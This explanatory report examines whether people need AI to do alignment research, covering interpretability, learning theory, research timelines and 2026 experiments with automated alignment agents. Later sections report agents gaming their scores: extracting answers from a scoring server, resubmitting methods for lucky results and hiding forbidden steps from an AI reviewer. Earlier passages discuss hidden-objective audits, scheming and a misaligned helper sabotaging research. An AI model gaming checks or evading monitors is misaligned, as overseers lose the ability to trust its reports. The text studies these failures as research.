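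Researchers therefore use AI to write the labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and suggest what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and OpenAI scored the explanation by the accuracy of the predictions. The study covered all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

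Following a whole chain of reasoning takes more work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that people needed a few hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of only tens of words. Anthropic expected longer reasoning to require better methods and perhaps AI assistance. At that stage, people could confirm particular claims about a model's internals, but in practice they already needed AI to search all of the internals.

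An inspection can still succeed without covering everything. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) secretly trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But all the teams knew there was something to find.

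Showing that a model has no hidden dangerous patterns is much harder. The features found in Claude 3 Sonnet left up to a third of the variation in its activity unexplained, so a dangerous pattern might not appear among them. People can spot-check AI-written labels, but that mostly catches common mistakes. If ten important labels out of 34 million were wrong, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.03% chance of including any of them. Inspection lets people avoid relying on a system's descriptions of itself, but they still have to decide what its parts mean. For a large model, they make most of those decisions using labels that another AI wrote.

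### Systems understood before anyone builds them

People might not need to inspect a finished system if they understood its design well enough in advance, as Deep Blue's programmers understood how it searched for moves. Vanessa Kosoy set out a plan for this in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018). Researchers would try to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn and act, use it to prove that a certain kind of AI would do what its users want, and then build that kind of AI.

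One obstacle is that standard theories of ideal agents assume that the agent can consider a complete description of the true world. No real agent can, because the agent is only part of the world. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can know some things about the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each action by its expected result in the worst case that fits what it knows, then chooses the action that does best.

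Suppose such an agent knows only that a coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. Someone offers it a bet in which it wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. In the worst case, the coin lands heads 40% of the time and the bet's expected value is 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $10 = −$2, so the agent declines. An ordinary ideal agent would have to choose a single probability before deciding.

The theory has produced theorems about simple problems. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines whose odds may not be fixed. Kosoy proved limits on how much the agent loses while it learns which option has the best worst case. These results are a long way from a practical design for a system that can write software or do research.

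The main objection is that a theorem about an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't guarantee anything about the neural networks AI companies build, which may not work like such an agent. Companies train these networks and find out afterwards what they can do. Kosoy hopes that a good enough theory would also explain why existing methods work, which could let researchers adapt them. Nobody has shown that a theory can do this, and it would have to advance very quickly to be ready before superhuman AI is built.

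Kosoy's approach would relieve people of judging each output, but they would still have to judge whether the theory's assumptions hold for the real system and whether its definition of what users want is right. The approach doesn't need AI even to develop the theory, although AI could speed up that work considerably. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could presumably prove theorems about learning agents, and Lean could check the proofs. People would still have to choose which theorems were worth proving.

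## Could people do the same research alone if they had more time?

Nobody has shown that people need AI to do alignment research, or that they could finish it without AI. More time would let them run more experiments, train more researchers and correct more mistakes. It would help less if the solution depends on an idea that no human can understand, or on a question that no experiment can settle. People may not get that time, because AI is improving much faster than new researchers can learn the subject.

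### Three paths

Carlsmith compares three ways to reach an aligned superintelligence. One is the humans-only path. On the alignment MVP path, people first build an AI that can safely do the research. On the enhanced human labour path, people first make themselves better at research and then solve the problem.

Carlsmith argues that if people can align a superintelligence on their own, they can also do it by first building an MVP, an AI that safely does good research. An MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and people who can solve the problem without help can also solve it with an MVP's help. Leike reasons similarly when he claims that an automated researcher could solve the problem if people can.

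The reverse doesn't follow, because people might be able to build an MVP and still be unable to align a superintelligence without its help. Carlsmith also expects the MVP path to be faster. He notes that building an AI to help with a task isn't always worthwhile, as with folding laundry. It makes sense when people would struggle to do the task alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the task. He thinks alignment plausibly meets these conditions.

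He doubts that many people planned to take the humans-only path. The classic idea was to build an aligned "seed AI", less capable than a superintelligence, that would stay aligned as it improved itself. Under that plan, AI would already do part of the alignment research.

Carlsmith calls an MVP that is merely more efficient than top human researchers "only a speed-up". If 10,000 copies of an MVP, each exactly as good as a top researcher, solved the problem in two years, they would have done 20,000 researcher-years of work. If people could divide the work equally well, 400 top researchers could do it in 50 years, so AI help would be required only if nobody could wait that long. But if the MVP has better ideas than any person could, the 400 researchers might never solve the problem, in which case AI help would be required in principle.

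An MVP that is no better than people might also build a better researcher, which then finishes the job. With more time, people could have built that researcher themselves, but they would still be relying on AI to finish. To show that AI only saves time, one would have to show that people could also finish the job without it.

### Is an AI researcher easier to align than a superintelligence?

In one sense, an MVP is by definition no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do alignment research better than any person and would itself count as an MVP. But an MVP is useless if it arrives only after people have solved the problem, so the MVP path requires a weaker system that people can align first. Carlsmith says he is assuming that weaker systems are no harder to align.

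There are good reasons to think automated researchers are easier to align than superhuman AI. Leike expects people to understand an automated researcher's work. People could also keep supervising the researcher, so their safety wouldn't have to depend entirely on its aims.

Others think that automating top-level research already involves almost all of the difficulty of aligning superintelligence. Carlsmith disagrees, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own, but he discusses a view that would make an MVP very hard to build. On this view, any AI that can do serious science as well as the best people will scheme by default, meaning that it will pursue a hidden objective. Serious research requires repeatedly asking what one is trying to achieve and why, and an AI that does this might settle on aims its developers never intended. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine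 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), broadly endorses this concern about reflection.

Even if that view is right, an MVP would be no harder to align than a superintelligence, since a superintelligence could also do serious science. But the MVP might be hardly any easier to align, in which case building one first would help little.

The argument also assumes that the MVP's help is safe. In practice, a company would have an AI that seemed safe but, if misaligned, could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas, a danger people working alone don't face. So although the MVP path may be open whenever the humans-only path is, a company could still fail on it where patient human researchers would have succeeded. Carlsmith accepts that with enough time, it would probably make sense to go as far as possible with the labour people trust most, which for a while would be human. He thinks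 people who did this might still choose to build an MVP rather than a superintelligence.

### A proof too long for one person

The classification of finite simple groups is a good example of how much further many people can get together than any one of them could alone. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all, as 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

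About a hundred mathematicians proved the theorem, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred papers that run to more than 10,000 pages. One person reading a page an hour would need five working years to read them, and would have needed far longer than a lifetime to write them.

Hardly anyone could check the whole proof, so each author had to trust other authors' theorems, sometimes wrongly. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part relied on an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, adding more than 1,200 pages.

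Mathematicians had time to correct the mistake, and the theorem held. The delay did little harm because nobody's life depended on the missing part. If the case for switching on a superintelligence had a similar gap, people might not have two decades to find it.

People can also replace some of this trust with checking. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important early part of the classification. The theorem's original proof filled 255 pages. The team's work took six years and used a proof checker but no AI. At the same rate, one team would need about 235 years to check 10,000 pages, and ten teams about 24. People could therefore do this work without AI, though AI could shorten it enormously.

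The classification of finite simple groups gives some reason to think that people could do alignment research without AI if they had enough time. But mathematicians could divide that long proof into pieces that at least one person understood, so it is evidence only about research that can be divided in the same way.

### What more time may not buy

A superintelligence might produce an argument that people can't divide up in this way, because some step requires holding more in mind than any human can. Adding people wouldn't help with that step. Carlsmith gives the example of a giant team of average crowd workers trying to evaluate new work in string theory. They would probably fail even if someone broke the task into small parts, and he suggests that physicists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory.

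The comparison is weaker if the crowd workers have unlimited time, because some of them could spend ten years learning physics. It's unclear whether there are ideas that a person couldn't grasp with any amount of study. Even if there are, they would rule out the humans-only path only if every workable way of aligning a superintelligence depended on them, since people need to understand just one.

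Other results may depend on experiments with stronger models than anyone has built. People could study today's models for a century without learning whether their findings apply to stronger ones. To use the extra time well, they might have to build a slightly stronger model, stop to study it, and repeat. People would still do the research alone, since the models would only be its subject, but each new model would bring them closer to building a dangerous one.

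The experiments could need far more computing power as well as more time. Developers begin by training a language model on huge amounts of text, a stage called pre-training. Carlsmith notes that if pre-training produced scheming models by default, researchers might have to try many different versions of it to find one that didn't.

Some people worry that researchers will never be able to experiment safely on a superintelligence, because it could take over as soon as it existed. Carlsmith replies that a superintelligence should at least be easier to contain if people only examine its internals and don't try to use it.

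More time may also fail to settle disputes. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which experiments can test, from conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. Conceptual research includes working out how an AI might become dangerous and choosing an overall strategy. He thinks people have a fairly strong record in the empirical sciences. They have made some progress in philosophy and politics, but many disagreements there have lasted for centuries.

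Carlsmith quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky said that people in the effective altruism movement had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano on alignment. He thought that both men were honest and that people still couldn't tell who was right. If another hundred years of argument wouldn't settle such a dispute, the people deciding whether to build a superintelligence could still believe the wrong side.

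Alignment is a young field, though, and ten years is a short time. Some of its older arguments, such as those about whether models might deceive their developers, have become testable as models have improved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its predictions. Extra time therefore helps more when it brings new ways to test ideas than when people spend it repeating the same debate.

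AI doesn't yet offer an obvious way to settle these disputes. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked models to score philosophical arguments and to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. These results concern current models, so they don't rule out help from better ones.

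### A thousand people for a year, or one person for a thousand years

How long people would need also depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling everything a factory uses will at least double its output, but two research teams may discover the same thing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

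Some work has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

Suppose a problem would take one researcher 1,000 years, and 5% of the work consists of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. If the rest divides perfectly, the time needed by N researchers is:

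years needed = 50 + 950 / N

A thousand researchers would take about 51 years. A million would save less than one more year.

Real work rarely divides perfectly, because people duplicate each other's efforts and have to keep up with each other's results. Economists often allow for this by assuming that the rate of progress rises with some power of the number of researchers. With a power of 0.4, for instance, a thousand researchers make progress only about 16 times as fast as one. Trammell thinks even these models are too optimistic about very large groups, since they imply that enough researchers could make progress at any speed.

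Hiring more people is a poor substitute for delaying superhuman AI. An extra thousand researchers would let a field try many ideas at once, but an extra ten years would give it time to run experiments that build on one another and to train students into experts.

AI researchers could be more numerous than people and think faster, so they could speed up some of the sequential work as well. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could get through a century of sequential reasoning in two years. But thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* describes a hypothetical AI company with 50 times the workforce of a normal one, 50 times as much time to work in sequence, and only world-class staff. It gives a best guess of about 20 times the normal company's rate of progress, despite 2,500 times as much labour.

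Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main obstacle to faster progress in AI capabilities. If the same is true of alignment, people would lose less time by working without AI, because AIs would have to wait for the experiments too. They would lose much more if alignment depends more on long chains of reasoning.

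Many copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that Einstein working with Niels Bohr could have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

### How fast is the deadline approaching?

METR tracks AI progress by measuring each model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds at each one. The time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone.

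Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times in three years, roughly the length of a British doctorate, and become about a thousand times longer. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

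The measure is meant to capture work that can't be split up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every fix reveals a new problem.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from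 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The trend's meaning for real research is more disputed. METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how people use AI inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work followed METR's trend with a fixed delay, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

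This shows why a research programme that takes decades might miss the deadline even if it would eventually have succeeded, though it doesn't give a date for superhuman AI. The deadline also depends partly on AI help. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to the research, so without AI's help people would have more time to do alignment research themselves.

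AI already speeds up part of scientists' work in other fields. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and checking results.

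These are scientists' own estimates, and few alignment experiments need a physical laboratory. But alignment researchers still have to test ideas and check the results. If AI proposes ten times as many alignment methods but people can test only as many as before, the research won't go ten times as fast. AI will save much more time where it can also run the tests and people can trust the results.

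### Making people smarter

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI have a different answer to the shortage of ability. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and they favour using the time gained to enhance human intelligence. They think today's researchers are far from knowing how to align a superintelligence, and that if the first attempt fails, people may not survive to learn from it. Smarter people might be better at recognising a bad plan before anyone tried it.

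They are also sceptical of getting the extra ability from AI. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't tell which of two honest humans is right about alignment, they will struggle even more to judge AIs that may be lying. Enhanced people could both do the research and judge it. Carlsmith points out that they might also have human values by default, whereas developers have to find a way to give an AI the right aims.

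One proposed way to raise human intelligence is to select embryos by using their genes to predict IQ. The highest of ten embryos' scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the embryos' predicted IQs had a standard deviation of 3 points, choosing the highest would therefore gain about 4.6 points on average. Gene editing might produce larger gains, but with either method the children would need decades to become researchers.

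Yudkowsky therefore suggested looking for treatments that would work on adults. He described comparing people's genomes with their accomplishments, working out what the relevant genes do, and finding a drug or protein with a similar effect. Others hope to connect brains to computers.

The most ambitious method is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. An emulated researcher could work faster than a person and make copies of itself, advantages that Carlsmith thinks other kinds of enhancement would lack. Its aims would come from a person rather than from training, so if the emulation was accurate, relying on it would be more like trusting a colleague than trusting an AI.

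If any of these methods worked well enough, people might not need AI to do alignment research, even if today's researchers could never finish it. It is unclear how much smarter people would have to become. Carlsmith says that anyone who thinks an alignment MVP couldn't solve the problem needs to explain why enhanced people would do better. One possible explanation is that an MVP need only match today's best researchers, while enhanced people could surpass them.

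Enhancement would probably take a long time, and Carlsmith worries that it would require companies to hold back AI longer than they are willing to. He supports using AI to speed up the work. Yudkowsky also considered having an AI search for treatments that make adults smarter, but he thought an AI that understood biology well enough to find them would probably kill everyone. If people could develop the treatments only with such an AI, this path would still depend on AI, though for biology rather than alignment research.

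## What have automated alignment researchers achieved so far?

In 2026, teams of AI agents outperformed human researchers on several alignment problems at low cost. In each case, people had already built a way to score the answers. Agents have done much worse on research that is hard to score, and they have sometimes raised their scores by cheating. AI can speed up some alignment research, but nobody has tested whether people could have matched these results with more time.

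### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 mainly had to train a strong model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They worked with a weak supervisor about an eighth the size of the strong model.

Wen and colleagues measured success by PGR, the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days. If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the strong model scored about 65%, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean that it scored about 79%.

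The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, so the agents probably had about seven times as much working time. The agents could also invent methods, while the two researchers were tuning existing ones.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the labels the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by favouring examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured using the strong model's internal representations. Wen and colleagues called that idea "alien", though they could explain how it worked.

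The agents also benefited from the different starting points that people gave them, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. People also chose the problem, assembled the data and built the scoring system, so Clark leaves out a lot when he calls proposing research directions the only meaningful human role in the work (*Import AI 454*).

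The best method carried over fairly well to new tasks. It reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code, which was still double the human result. The second method tested reached 0.75 on maths but made the strong model worse on code. That method relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

Anthropic also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues tried only one method, and they suspect that they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. A PGR of 0.97 on two small models therefore doesn't mean that the agents had nearly solved the problem of supervising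 stronger models.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Anthropic published a study of failures that matter more directly to users. For each of ten kinds of misbehaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small model. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. They couldn't train it to copy a more capable model.

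Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. If a model behaves well 40% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results in a way that penalised unevenness. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30% overall, rather than the simple average of 50%.

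| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else | 26% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage | 41% |
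| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows is false | 82% |
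| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |

The agents might have found methods that worked only on those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues tested the methods in other ways. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On nearly all the failures, the selected methods also did better in audits where one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, though these models were still small by current standards, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

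Anthropic then tried something closer to the plan of using AI to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not new training methods. According to Anthropic's full report, Sonnet 5's best attempt used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

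This is an impressive result for so little data, but it covers only the ten failures in the test, and production training also has to address others, such as political bias. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could use the same kind of audit that produced the final score to choose among more than 50 attempts. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks, which a new model would normally go through.

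### One idea against 150 attempts

The August study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then put into practice and scored. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and on all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea.

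The comparison is uneven because the human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and learned from each result. If each attempt had a 2% chance of being excellent, four attempts, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would have an 8% chance of including an excellent one, and 150 attempts would have a 95% chance. So the agents could win easily without having better ideas on average. Scores also vary by chance, so the highest of 150 will probably overstate how good that method is.

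On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero. A method might fail that check by making a model safer but worse at mathematics, for example. Unlike the human researchers, the agents could respond to such a result by trying a gentler version.

How far the agents lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, against 20% for the average human idea. But Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, which came from one person with one attempt.

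Anthropic suggests that people could choose the measures, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods. It doesn't treat its comparison of people and AI as a direct contest, and the human researchers were able to use AI to find papers and write up their ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas gave the agents a better start. They ran 30 searches that began with a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not have needed new advice from experts. But all the agents had access to a survey of human research, and they relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in one run, the share of the gap closed fell from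 29% to 21%.

### Gaming the score

In both studies, some agents found ways to raise their scores without improving their methods. In the April study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak supervisor. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting and seeing whether the score went up.

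The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones when the researchers tried to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

In August, Anthropic found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. If an unchanged method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 25 submissions will be about 4 points too high on average. In other cases, agents used training data that imitated the benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI system that reviewed their plans. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and none produced a method that Anthropic reported.

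The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Anthropic caught. Even rare cheating can do a lot of damage if a laboratory lets agents work unattended and adopts whatever scores highest, because an inflated score is more likely to be the highest. Anthropic concludes that automated researchers need tests they can't tamper with, and that people should inspect their methods as well as their results.

Automating the research in the August study produced more work than people could inspect, so other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the checking. One monitor read the code for each method before it ran, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a third searched the agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but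 it warned that future models might not.

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact's alignment team reports similar behaviour in its own experiments. In one experiment, agents taught a model made-up concepts, and the scores improved so steadily that the researcher thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row to take advantage of random variation in the scores.

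The most successful run was one where the scoring system failed. The agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their first attempts already got top marks, so they could not raise their score. They then built harder tests and used them to find better methods, and they did much the same when the team repeated the experiment. This suggests that a score can distract agents from the goal it is meant to measure, although two runs of one task are weak evidence.

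### Research without a score

Much alignment research has no reliable score. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suggests writing detailed marking criteria for some of this work, letting AI researchers optimise for them, and revising the criteria until they are hard to game. Arcadia Impact's experience shows how difficult this could be. It asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading through the AI safety community, with a language model scoring the results. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had realised that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting it. When the team told them to do proper research, they mostly kept chasing the score. The team had chosen the post's conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged the agents to cut corners.

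In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human experts as judges instead. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about how to control the personas language models adopt. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading AI conference.

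Both reviewers rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired their own computing systems and run hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

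Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the score in these runs. Their sample was very small, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have biased them. A third run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, had nearly all the same problems.

Other evaluations have found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading AI agents on interpretability research and found that they could make real discoveries about what goes on inside a model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined how agents carry out long AI research projects and found that they sometimes reached competitive solutions but rarely came up with anything truly new.

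If agents work best when they have a good measure, it matters whether they can build one. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta study published at the end of October, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to create difficult tests for other AI research agents. The agent chose its own subject and produced a test that was far too easy to be useful, since Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on it.

Human direction helped the agent build harder tests, especially when it was detailed. In one test, models had to judge whether an author's reply resolved a reviewer's criticism of a paper. Opus 5 scored 83% on the version the agent built from a one-sentence instruction, and 66% on the version it built from a detailed plan and a human-selected list of sources. On another test, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the score fell only from 91% to 84%. Each test had just ten tasks. People were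 better at deciding what to measure and how in these experiments, but Li and colleagues expect human direction to matter less as models improve.

### How much work does this save?

AI help was already useful before these experiments. By late 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the transcripts of models' behaviour. Alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep such tools. If the smaller team with the tools did as much as the full team would without them, each person would be getting 11 to 33% more done.

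More recent figures show much heavier use. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, so this doesn't mean research was going four times as fast. People still had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers.

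The savings are much larger on problems that are easy to score. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for its experiments, while Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher would earn in an eight-hour day.

The agents could try so many methods because each took only about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. If each method took three days, five agents trying 30 methods each would need 90 days instead of two. Some failures may also be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise for. Alignment research could then fall behind research that makes AI more capable, where feedback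 is easier to get.

### Could people have found these methods?

Neither Anthropic study tested whether AI help was required. To do that, the researchers would have had to give people as many attempts as the agents had, the same feedback, and enough time to use it. The human baseline was a week's work by two people in the April study and one idea, or occasionally two, from each participant in the August study.

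A human team could probably have carried out a search as large as the one in August. If a researcher took a full day to devise, program and test each method, seven people could get through all 1,601 in about a year, for about $1.9 million. At a week per method, it would take 35 people. An AI company could afford either team. It seems likely that the team would have found methods as good as the agents' best ones, because most of the agents' methods were variations on published techniques, but nobody knows. By this estimate, the work did not require AI help in principle or in practice. It would require AI help by the deadline only if the company needed the results within days or weeks.

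The April methods also seem to be within human reach. Wen and colleagues say the ideas "remain understandable to humans" and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. That is good evidence that people could still judge this research, though it doesn't show they would have had the ideas themselves. Several agents succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail, so a human team might have abandoned them too early.

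The methods so far have been easy to check, but Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward automated researchers only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. They suggest training the agents to produce work that people can follow. Anthropic warns that the result could otherwise be an "alien science", in which methods score well but people can't tell whether they are sound.

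## If people cannot check advanced AI, how can they check the AI that helps them?

OpenAI and Anthropic want AI help because people may not be able to judge very capable AI systems. But a helper good enough to judge such a system, or to work out how to align it, would itself be very capable. If people can check its help, they might have managed without it, and if they can't, they seem to have no good reason to rely on it.

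People can often check an answer they couldn't have found, such as a list of 300 people who are all friends with each other or a proof in Lean, so AI help can be both checkable and required in practice. The harder case is help that consists of a judgement people can't confirm. For example, an AI critic may report that it found no flaws in a plan, or an AI doing research may conclude that a training method will still work on a much stronger model.

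### Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's objections

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that people can't check the plans of an AI that is smarter than they are. Such an AI considers options they would never think of, and its plans take effect in a world they only partly understand. People could foresee everything an AI's plan would do only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that area. He concludes that if an AI's output is powerful enough to save the world, people won't be able to check it before using it.

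He compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they don't know.

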